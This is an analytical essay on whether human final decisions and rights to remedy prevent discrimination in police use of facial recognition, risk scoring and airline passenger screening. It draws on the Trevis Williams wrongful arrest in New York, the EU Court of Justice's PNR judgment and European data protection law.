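# Human final decisions and rights to remedy as safeguards against discrimination in AI-assisted policing

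## The two safeguards and why people expect them to prevent discrimination

Police forces use software to compare faces with photographs, screen travellers and score people on their risk of committing a crime. The software makes mistakes, which can affect some groups more than others. Lawmakers, courts and police forces have mostly responded with two safeguards. The first is a final decision requirement, a rule that an official, not software, must decide on any action that affects a person. The second is a right to remedy, which covers whatever a wronged person can obtain, such as an explanation, a correction, the deletion of data, compensation, a court ruling or a change of policy.

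The human decision is meant to stop an error before it harms anyone, and the remedy is meant to put right any error that the decision misses. Whether this works depends on what officials do when the system gives them a name. An arrest in New York in 2025 illustrates how many officials can be involved.

### From a hallway camera to a jail cell

On 10 February 2025, a woman who cleaned an apartment building in Manhattan saw a delivery man exposing himself in a hallway mirror. He was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and, she thought, weighed about 160 pounds. In April, the New York Police Department (NYPD) arrested Trevis Williams for it. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, weighed 230 pounds and, according to his phone, was about 12 miles away at the time. Most of what follows comes from a New York Times report on his arrest (2025).

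The police had surveillance video of the suspect but no name, so they used retrospective facial recognition, which compares a face in a stored image with a database of photographs. Live facial recognition instead compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the system is set to look for. *Eyes on the Watchers* (Cronin, Saavedra Rionda and colleagues), a guide from an international network of civil liberties organisations, divides a retrospective search into four steps. The software finds the face in the image, scales and crops it to a standard pose, converts the pixels into a form that a computer can compare, and scores the result against the stored photographs. The police then receive a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces.

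According to the NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the department's stored photographs come from arrests and parole. Williams's photograph had been in that collection for about a week. Police had photographed him after a fight led to an assault charge, which ended in March without a conviction.

From there the case ran through a series of human decisions:

1. A detective decided to search by face and sent the video to the NYPD's Facial Identification Section.
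2. The section reported no match.
3. A few hours later the same detective filed a possible match after all. It came from a different unit, the Special Activities Unit of the Intelligence Division. This detail appears in the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the public defenders who represented Williams. They did not know how the second unit had found someone when the first had not.
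4. An examiner picked Williams as the best candidate and wrote a report. It described him as a "possible match" and warned that this was "not probable cause to arrest".
5. Investigators placed his photograph among six, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and showed them to the victim.
6. The victim picked Williams. "Confident it is him", a detective wrote.
7. On 21 April officers caught Williams entering the subway through an exit gate, learned that colleagues wanted to question him, and took him into custody. He denied being the man in the images and asked the detective to look up his employment records.
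8. The police charged him the next day. They never asked Amazon, for whom the victim believed the flasher worked, who delivered to that building.

Williams spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. He told ABC7 New York that the man the police wanted was "eight inches shorter than me and 70 pounds lighter" (*Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*).

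The software only produced a ranking, and people did everything else. The department's defence rests on this human involvement. A spokesman said that the NYPD never makes an arrest based on facial recognition alone, and that the victim's identification supplied the grounds for this one. The examiner's report correctly labelled the match an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiries but not an arrest by itself. Requiring a human to make the final decision would have changed nothing here, because officials were already making every decision.

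Nobody knows how often facial recognition contributes to wrongful arrests. As of June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at over a dozen in recent years. That count includes only cases that became public, and the NYPD, which runs thousands of searches a year, does not track how many succeed or fail.

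### How police software comes to treat groups differently

One wrongful arrest of a Black man does not show discrimination. A difference between groups could come from the software's errors, the records it runs on, or police decisions about where to use it, so it helps to consider these separately.

A face matching system reports a possible match when the similarity score is above a set threshold. If the software separates the faces of one group less well than those of another, a single threshold will produce more false matches in the first group. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of comparisons or searches in which the software reports a match for someone who is not the person sought. Risk scores have the same problem. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes COMPAS, a program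 that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labelled higher risk.

If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, they will record more crime there, even if the true level is average. Software trained on those records will flag the same neighbourhood, more officers will go there, and they will record still more crime. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes this feedback loop in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. The study draws on the work of Lum and Isaac, who warned that models trained on biased police data will reproduce the bias.

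Face searches also depend on police records, because a search of arrest photographs can only return people whom the police have arrested. A group that the police arrest more often therefore faces more of the risk of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. In New York, a court-appointed monitor examined the NYPD's specialised street units for 2025 and found that 91% of the people they stopped were Black or Hispanic, according to Lane (2026), in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*. That share alone proves little, since these units work in particular neighbourhoods and a stop puts a photograph on file only if an arrest follows. But the monitor also found that the units made unconstitutional stops more often than the rest of the department.

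Police also choose whom to look for and where. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) reports that London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a Black Caribbean festival, in 2016 and 2017, and stopped several innocent people after the system misidentified them. A camera at a Black festival scans mostly Black faces, so most of the people it misidentifies will be Black.

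The law classes these effects as direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment of a person because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. For example, an officer who arrests only the Black candidates on a list discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a rule or practice that applies to everyone disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that intent does not matter for indirect discrimination because the test is based on effects. However, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, an unequal effect is lawful if the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

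If the unequal effects of police software count as discrimination, most would be indirect discrimination, since few forces program race into a system on purpose. Catching offenders is a legitimate aim, so the argument tends to be about whether the tool is a proportionate way to pursue it. The two safeguards matter legally here as well as practically, because a force can more easily defend a tool with unequal errors if it can show that a person catches most of them and that people affected by errors that aren't caught in time can get redress.

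### Why a person should take the decision

The most obvious reason is that people catch errors. A second look helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the machine, but in face searches resemblance can mislead both. The software picks the faces in a large collection that most resemble the suspect's. An examiner, and later a witness, must then say whether the selected face resembles the suspect's, which it will even if the person is innocent. Innocent lookalikes are the hardest case for a human to reject. Karen Newirth, a lawyer who specialises in eyewitness evidence, told The New York Times that combining the software's selection with human judgement "compounds the problem".

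Context gives detectives a better way to check a face match. The software only compares faces, but a detective can also get the victim's estimate of the suspect's height, phone records or an employer's delivery rota. Such evidence corroborates the match if it supports the same conclusion and is independent of the software's output. Police in Detroit and Indiana must have corroborating evidence, such as fingerprints, DNA or phone data, before they put a face match into a photo lineup, but New York has no such rule.

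An official can also give reasons that a suspect can dispute. If a detective says "the victim picked you out and you have worked for Amazon", the suspect can challenge both claims, whereas a similarity score gives him nothing to dispute. An official who gives reasons can also answer for them, so naming a decision-maker makes it clear who is responsible when responsibility might otherwise be spread among the vendor, the technicians and the police.

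The last reason is respect, since many people think that nobody should lose their liberty without a hearing from another person who could be persuaded. Williams had only a limited hearing. When he said it wasn't him, the detective replied, "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you". The argument from respect would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than detectives, so it gives no reason to expect less discrimination. Error-catching and context are the reasons that bear directly on how many innocent people the police stop.

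But people discriminate too. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that algorithms sometimes discriminate because they copy human decisions, and that the judgment of a system depends on whether it is compared with real officials or imaginary fair ones. The discretion that lets an officer notice that a suspect is eight inches too tall also lets the officer give the benefit of the doubt to some people but not others. An override, a human decision that departs from the software's recommendation, can narrow or widen a gap between groups.

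Lawyers and regulators have come to ask specifically for meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reject the software's output. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision can be satisfied by anyone with access to the software, even without such a review.

### Why people also need a remedy

Some wrongful flags will get past any reviewer, and the people harmed by them need a remedy. Williams feared that the charge would put him on a sex offender registry, keep him out of work and stop him from collecting his twelve-year-old son from school. Compensation can make up for some harm of this kind. Correcting or deleting records helps prevent more of it, because a photograph or score left on file exposes the same person to further mistakes.

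Remedies also reveal patterns, which may be their most important use against indirect discrimination, since no single case reveals it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan on its website. The customer cannot see why, or whether the bank's system rejects a disproportionate share of women. Similarly, a wrongly arrested man knows that the police have the wrong person, but not how many others they have wrongly arrested or who those people were. Lawyers with many clients can begin to connect cases. Legal Aid knew of other clients whose wrongful arrests had started with a face search, including a man accused of attempted murder in 2022 and held for more than a month, and it asked the city's police inspector general to investigate. By late 2026 the department's searches had come under a watchdog's review, which The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new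 scrutiny in watchdog report* introduces through Williams's arrest.

Deterrence is the weakest argument for remedy. The idea is that a police force will make fewer mistakes if it has to pay for them. New York City paid over $117 million in 2025 to resolve claims of police misconduct of all kinds, according to the Legal Aid Society's *City Data New York City Paid Over 117 Million in 2025* (2026). But that money comes from the city's budget, so it may not affect the examiner who picked the wrong face or the commander who decided how much checking a match needs. An order to change a policy affects them more directly than a payout does.

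The two safeguards depend on each other, because a court that reviews an arrest has to examine somebody's reasons. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a face match and who later showed that he had not been in the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). To apply that standard, a court has to ask what other evidence the detective had, and that question makes sense only because a detective made the decision. If the system had issued the arrest order itself, the court could have looked at its score but could not have questioned anyone about the decision.

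Human review also depends on the right to remedy. A reviewer can approve a flag quickly and with the computer's backing, but rejecting one takes work and will bring criticism if the flagged person turns out to be the offender. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Without complaints, lawsuits or discipline for careless approvals, reviewers are under pressure only to approve. Both safeguards can also be missing at once. Radiya-Dixit audited three British police trials of facial recognition and found neither a reliable human check nor clear redress for people harmed in any of them.

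### What review does to a gap between groups

Suppose that software screens innocent people from two groups. It wrongly flags 50 in every 1,000 from group A and 5 in every 1,000 from group B (invented figures). A reviewer then checks each flag and rejects some.

| | Group A, per 1,000 | Group B, per 1,000 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's wrong flags | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 to 1 |
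| Left after reviewers reject 90% in both groups | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 to 1 |
| Left after reviewers reject 80% in A and 90% in B | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 20 to 1 |

If review works equally well for both groups, far fewer innocent people suffer and the absolute gap between the groups shrinks to a tenth of its size, but members of group A are still ten times as likely to suffer. If the reviewers do slightly worse on group A, the ratio doubles to 20 to 1, although group A is still much better off than with no review, since its figure falls from 50 to 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure. A resident of group A will care mostly about that drop, while a court that compares groups may care about the ratio.

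The general rule for each group is:

wrongful actions per innocent person screened = flag rate × (1 − rejection rate)

Here the flag rate is the software's false positive rate per person screened, and the rejection rate is the share of wrong flags that reviewers throw out. After review, the ratio between the two groups' rates of wrong flags equals the ratio of their flag rates multiplied by the ratio of the shares that reviewers let through. If reviewers reject the same share of wrong flags in both groups, the software's disparity doesn't change. To remove it, they would have to be much stricter with group A's flags. If they reject 90% of group B's wrong flags, they must reject 99% of group A's to bring both groups down to 0.5 wrong flags per 1,000 people screened.

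There is reason to fear that the inequality will run in the opposite direction. Reviewers may find the faces of group A harder to tell apart, or may expect its members to be guilty. Ten times as many flags may also leave them less time to review each one. Legislators cannot settle in advance whether these effects will occur, but experiments on reviewers can measure them.

The formula also doesn't account for who gets screened. If police cameras scan 60% of group A and 20% of group B, the per-member ratio between the groups triples from 10 to 1 to 30 to 1, even with the same software and reviewers. A reviewer who looks at one face at a time cannot notice this, but a court that looks at the whole policy can, which is another reason review and remedy cannot replace each other.

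A low false positive rate can also mislead reviewers about how often the software's matches are right. Radiya-Dixit imagines a crowd of 10,000 in which the software reports ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is seven in 10,000, or 0.07%, but only 30% of the matches are right, a share she calls the system's precision. The reviewer sees only the ten alerts, not the other 9,990 people, so a reviewer who trusts every alert because the error rate is 0.07% will be wrong seven times out of ten.

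### Objections

All of this assumes a high rejection rate, which many researchers doubt. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to search less for contrary evidence after receiving one. In the Council of Europe study, Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning from Wagner and colleagues that officials may "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared, "not having the time, context or skills to make an adequate decision". Time may be the hardest of these to provide, because overseers of algorithms "have many cases to review", as the policy scholar Ben Green said in an interview about email filters, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Some checks never take place. *Biometrics* (2026), a post by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition software, reports that some 8,700 of about 26,000 NYPD searches,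 a third, skipped a supervisor's check.

In the Williams case, the failure to ring Amazon looks like a search for contrary evidence that stopped too early, but one case cannot establish that automation bias explains the whole error. Detectives fixed on the wrong suspect long before they had computers, and a confident eyewitness can have the same effect. Instead of denying automation bias, defenders of human review can better respond by designing the work so that less depends on alertness. The rule in Detroit and Indiana does this by forbidding detectives to take the next step after a match until they hold other evidence. Experiments and case records are needed to show how far such measures raise the rejection rate.

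Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid solely automated decisions, others stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's output, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they make faulty and controversial tools look acceptable. Agencies and vendors that would struggle to defend a tool on its merits can point instead to the person who makes the final decision. A ban on solely automated decisions is especially easy to satisfy, because a decision no longer counts as solely automated once an official clicks "approve".

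Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Then the public would have to have the chance to review that justification democratically and approve it before the agency adopts the tool.

This is a strong argument against relying on a final decision requirement alone, but a weaker one against having the requirement at all. Green's first stage allows human review wherever the evidence supports it, and nothing in the Williams case suggests that he would have been better off with fewer people involved. Democratic approval may also fail to protect minorities. If a tool's errors fall mainly on a minority, the majority can approve it with little risk to itself, and the people affected will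 still need a court. Cronin and colleagues take Green's worry about legitimacy further. They argue that no legislation can currently make police facial recognition safe and that the police should not have it. They still publish minimum standards, but state explicitly that the standards do not promote its use.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, because blame for the system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it.

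Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. Elish does not deny that the operators' actions made things worse, but she traces their mistakes to the people who designed the control room and to managers who had ignored trouble with the plant's filters.

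A law requiring a human to make the final decision could create the same arrangement. The force buys the software, someone sets the threshold, and a manager decides how many alerts each examiner must clear in an hour, but the examiner's name goes on the report. Osorio's suit in Kentucky, for example, is against the detective.

Whether that is unfair depends on what the person could have done. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments and only minutes to act. If the complaint is right, the detective in Kentucky worked under a policy that already treated face matches only as leads, and could have checked whether Osorio had been at the bank. In New York, ten weeks passed between the offence and the arrest. Elish's objection is strongest where a reviewer has only a score to go on, seconds to decide and no power to say no, so that the human involvement is not meaningful. A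 remedy against the individual then targets the wrong person, and a claimant needs one against the police force that bought the software and assigned the staff.

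## Airline passenger screening: an EU court makes human review and redress conditions

Police units in the European Union (EU) screen air passengers before they enter or leave the EU. Software compares booking details with police databases and with profiles of suspicious travel, and an official must check every match. In June 2022 the EU's highest court upheld this system on the condition that the human check works and that passengers can challenge the result. The judges set out what each safeguard requires, including the records that reviewers must keep.

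### From a booking to a border check

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record for its own business purposes. The record may include the itinerary, contact details, payment information, seat number and baggage, according to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires airlines to send this data to a passenger information unit, a law enforcement body that each member state except Denmark must set up.

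According to a European Commission working document (2020), software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, such as Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents, before the plane is due to arrive or leave. It also applies pre-determined criteria, or targeting rules, which the units build from past investigations and intelligence. One rule might pick out passengers who fly a route that drug traffickers often use, bought their tickets at the last moment and paid in cash. Targeting rules therefore pick out people the police were not already looking for, because they travel the way earlier offenders did.

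A member of the unit must then review each match by hand and either confirm or discard it. The unit sends confirmed matches to the police, customs or another authority on a national list, and officials there decide whether to act, for example by checking the passenger on arrival. The directive forbids these officials to base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on the automated result. A wrong match therefore leads to action against a passenger only if the reviewer, who sees only data, confirms it and an officer then decides to act on it.

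### Why the Court made review a condition

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022). The Court of Justice described the screening as a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and held that it seriously interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection. Such interference is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim, is suited to achieving it and goes no further than strictly necessary.

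Fighting terrorism and serious crime is a legitimate aim, but the software's errors cast doubt on whether the screening is a suitable way to pursue it. The software uses unverified data, and reviewers found that at least five in six of the people it identified in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches. The Court accepted that the screening had still found passengers who posed a risk. But because there were so many errors, it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

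This goes further than requiring a human to make the final decision. On the Court's reasoning, a state whose reviewers approve everything loses its justification for the screening itself. The Court required states to equip their reviewers properly and left the results to be checked later, but unlike Ben Green, it didn't ask for empirical evidence in advance that the review works.

### What reviewers need

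The Court of Justice held that each unit must have enough staff and equipment to carry out its reviews. States must also give reviewers clear and precise rules, and each unit must adopt objective review criteria so that its reviews are uniform. A reviewer may forward a match only if something supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The unit must document the whole process, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.

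Written criteria make it harder for reviewers to apply a looser standard to one group's matches, unless the criteria are skewed. The directive also forbids targeting rules based on ethnic origin, religion, political views, health and several other personal characteristics. The Court read this as a ban on indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a neutrally worded rule is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Rules should concern what people do when preparing for and making a journey, and should take account of exonerating as well as incriminating facts. Units must update the rules regularly to reduce false matches. Even when the rules meet these requirements, reviewers must check for discrimination and hold back a match if they have reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result.

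A reviewer probably can't do this for indirect discrimination. Suppose many people on the drug route in the Commission's example are visiting relatives, often book late and pay cash, and mostly share an ethnic origin. A reviewer who opens one record may recognise a family visit and discard the match. But the record won't show whether the rule flags this group far more often than other passengers. Checking that would require counting matches by ethnic origin, and the directive prohibits units from processing data that reveal it. National authorities told the European Commission that their systems block or delete such data. Names and nationalities stay in the record, but they are poor indicators of ethnic origin.

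The Court also required each unit's data protection officer and each country's supervisory authority, which can inspect the targeting rules and databases, to monitor whether the processing discriminates. Because they can look beyond single matches, they are better placed than a reviewer to notice that a rule affects mainly one community, but they too lack data on ethnic origin.

### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

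The Court of Justice ruled out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The first reason is that the directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria, which rules out a system that changes its own criteria while it runs. The second is that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to find out why a program matched a particular passenger. The reviewer would then have no reasoning to check, and the passenger would have none to challenge in court, especially on the ground that the result was discriminatory. The Court concluded that the technology could make individual review redundant and deprive people of their right to an effective remedy.

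Reviewers need to know why the software picked a passenger to judge whether the reason was discriminatory, which the Court wanted them to do. Looking for independent evidence that the passenger is involved in crime may be enough to catch a mistaken match, just as a detective with an unexplained face match can check where the suspect was. But that evidence can't establish why the software chose the passenger. Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the Court in this case, had made a similar point in his opinion. He held that human review is effective only if people can understand why the algorithm produced a match, as the digital rights network EDRi explains in *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*.

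The Court's two reasons don't cover the same systems. If engineers train a model on past cases, fix its weights and have officials approve it before use, it might count as pre-determined because it doesn't modify itself. But if nobody can explain its matches, it defeats review and remedy just as a self-modifying system would. A state could defend such a model using the Court's definition of "pre-determined", while a passenger could challenge it using the Court's argument about opacity. The passenger seems to have the better case, because the Court separately requires that people be able to understand how the criteria and programs work.

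### What passengers and courts must be able to learn

The directive gives passengers the right to see, correct and delete their data, to receive compensation for damage and to go to court. According to the Court of Justice, the information people need to use this last right depends on how far a case has gone.

Before any lawsuit, the authorities don't have to reveal the targeting rules or the programs that apply them, but they must make sure the passenger can understand enough about how the rules, the programs and the reviewers' criteria work to decide whether to sue. In court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the rules and how the programs operate. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

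Secrecy at the first stage is meant to keep smugglers from learning how to avoid detection. If the police told one smuggler that a late cash purchase had given him away, the next would book early and pay by card. But a general description of the system may not help an innocent passenger much. Someone who learns that the unit compares "travel patterns" with "risk indicators" still can't tell whether the rule in question falls mainly on people of one origin, which would be the central issue in a discrimination claim. The passenger may have to sue to find out whether there are grounds for a claim.

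### What the five-in-six figure shows

The Court of Justice took its error figure from the Commission's 2020 review. According to that figure, human reviewers cleared at least five of every six people (83%) whom the software identified and forwarded the rest.

These reviewers rejected most of the software's matches, so they clearly did not approve its results automatically, though automation bias may still have affected some of their decisions. The review comes before any contact with the police, so a passenger whose match the unit discards needn't face a check because of it.

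EDRi attributes this high share of errors to the rarity of serious offenders among air travellers, which means that even accurate software will mostly flag innocent people. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 100 of 10 million passengers are serious criminals, and that the software flags all 100 along with one in every 10,000 innocent passengers. About 1,000 of its 1,100 or so matches, or 91%, would be wrong.

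Reviewers may discard some matches that identify the right person. The European Commission reports that some states tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the directive. A reviewer in one of those states would discard a correct match with someone wanted for a minor crime.

The figure also doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. If 40 of the 100 forwarded passengers were innocent, there were 540 wrong matches and the reviewers caught 500 of them, or 93%. If all 100 were innocent, they caught 83%. To know which rate is closer to the truth, a unit would need the police to report what happened to the matches it forwarded. In some states the police report little, and the Commission found that they cited confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations as reasons.

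On discrimination the figure is silent, because it combines all passengers. The following invented example has the same overall result:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the software matched | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Discarded on review | 320 (80%) | 180 (90%) | 500 (83%) |
| Forwarded to the police | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Twice as many people from group A as from group B match at first, but four times as many are referred to the police. This could mean that reviewers are more suspicious of group A, or that more of its matches are correct. Only figures by group, together with the outcome of each police check, could show which explanation is right.

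The legal journal eucrim reports that the Commission, in its review, argued that the system was finding high-risk passengers without troubling honest ones, because units had forwarded only a small fraction of passengers' data. But a small fraction of a very large number can still be many people, and it doesn't show how many of them were innocent or whether they came disproportionately from one group.

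### Compliance before and after the judgment

Member states wrote human review into national law more consistently than the rules against discrimination. By 2020, according to the European Commission, every participating member state had adopted the duty to check matches by hand. But four had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory targeting rules, and five had left out the duty of the police and other authorities not to discriminate in their decisions.

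The case then returned to the Belgian Constitutional Court, which had asked the questions. Its *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) kept the screening but interpreted the existing law as requiring the new safeguards. The unit may not use self-learning systems, it must review a match within 24 hours under clear and precise rules, and the people concerned must receive enough information to decide whether to appeal. The deadline spares passengers a long wait but could put reviewers under pressure when there are many matches.

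The Constitutional Court annulled other parts of the law. Intelligence services could no longer use passenger data to monitor activities in general. Prosecutors could no longer approve searches of stored records, because they are not independent of the investigations that need the data. The ruling left criminal courts to decide whether prosecutors could still use evidence gathered under the annulled provisions. In April 2024 a committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2024) discussed a bill to amend the law in response to the ruling.

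The Belgian unit analysed 36.3 million travel movements in 2024, and its checks led to 166 arrests, according to Belga News Agency's *Analysis of airline passenger data resulted in 166 arrests in 2024* (2025). That is about one arrest for every 219,000 movements. Fifty of the arrests were for drug offences and ten for terrorism. Arrest totals give some idea of the benefits of screening, but they don't measure how well reviewers protect innocent passengers.

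Elsewhere, governments focused on another part of the judgment, which limited the screening of flights within the EU. A note for a meeting of member states cited "strong operational reasons" to keep covering such flights, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get round the ruling. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that the Commission assured them states wanted to comply.

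More than two years later, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some states had begun to adapt but that there was "still a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, urged governments to change their laws and practice. It also recommended precise rules on what to tell passengers and courts, and on when authorities may withhold information. It reissued the statement in July 2026, changing only one footnote, so its assessment of compliance dates from March 2025.

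A 2025 EU regulation on advance passenger information, the identity and flight data that airlines collect at check-in, sets criteria for selecting which flights within the EU to screen. The board considers these criteria consistent with the judgment. An agreement that took effect on 1 December 2026 also expands access to booking records by allowing Iceland to obtain them from airlines flying between the EU and Iceland, as Teige reports in *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* (2026).

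### Passengers who never find out

These rights to information and redress are of little use to people who don't know that the software matched them. If a reviewer discards the match, the passenger notices nothing. If the reviewer confirms it, the passenger may only be questioned for longer at passport control or have a suitcase searched, which could also happen at random. Few people would go to court over that, and even fewer would suspect that a targeting rule was the reason.

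According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, the Court seems to have introduced a duty to notify people after a positive match, since they could otherwise hardly decide "with full knowledge" whether to sue. But the Court never set out this duty explicitly, and it did not say when notice would be due or whether it would extend to people whose matches a reviewer had discarded. When the European Commission asked in 2020 how passengers learned of their rights, national authorities pointed to information on websites, which tells passengers that screening exists but not whether they have been matched.

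Redress need not begin with an individual passenger. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, so the Ligue des droits humains did not have to find someone whom the software had wrongly matched. Its case led to limits on screening throughout the EU and the annulment of parts of the Belgian law. Supervisory authorities can also inspect targeting rules, and the records that units must keep, without waiting for a complaint. For indirect discrimination, this may work better than individual lawsuits because the evidence lies in the pattern of matches.

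But this kind of redress depends on associations with the money and legal standing to sue, and on authorities that choose to investigate. It also does little for people already affected. The Ligue's case took more than six years from first filing to the Belgian ruling and brought no compensation to any traveller whom officers had wrongly pulled aside. To claim compensation, a traveller would still have to find out about the match.

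## What European and British statutes require

The ruling on air passengers interpreted a directive that describes the human check in detail, but no specific law covers most police software. In the EU, face searches and risk scores fall under general rules on police data and under the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for makers and users of artificial intelligence. The UK kept the police data rules when it left the EU, loosened them in 2025, and announced a separate law on facial recognition in November 2026.

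Few of these rules set a standard for how well a person must decide. Most restrict fully automated decisions, so their effect depends largely on how much an official must do before the restriction stops applying.

### Decisions that no person takes

The basic EU rule for police data is *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. Member states had to write it into national law by May 2018. Article 11 requires them to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state can allow such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

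An arrest is clearly serious enough to count, though a brief identity check on the street might not be. The condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing is harder to meet. An examiner, a witness and several detectives all made choices before the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York, so a European arrest with the same history would probably fall outside this prohibition.

Article 11 is stricter about special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and the biometric data that software extracts from a face to identify someone. A state that allows automated decisions based on such data must have suitable measures to protect the person. The article also prohibits profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour, if it results in discrimination on the basis of these categories. This applies whoever takes the final decision, so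 a force can't avoid the prohibition by adding a human reviewer. But someone has to show that the discrimination occurred, which is difficult without figures for each group.

### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the GDPR's restrictions on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

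The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law for businesses and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The Court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

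The Court worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. The woman would then be unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime, so the SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind police forces directly. It could arguably extend to them because the EU adopted the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive together and used almost the same words in their rules on automated decisions. A force that arrests nearly everyone its software identifies seems to draw strongly on the software's matches, even if an officer approves each arrest.

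The gap in protection is smaller, however, when one force runs the search and makes the arrest, because that force holds the match report and the detective's reasons. The gap reappears when a national laboratory or a private company runs the search and passes on only a name. A detective who treats the match as a lead and looks for corroboration doesn't draw strongly on it. The judgment is therefore most useful against forces that ignore their own policies, because it lets a court look at what officers habitually do with a match rather than only at who was formally in charge.

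### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Several concern the police, and most have exceptions that are as important as the bans themselves.

The EU AI Act forbids software that makes predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits about whether a person will commit a crime, according to Modulos' *The EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. The police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about people but not places, so it doesn't stop the feedback loop that skewed crime records can create.

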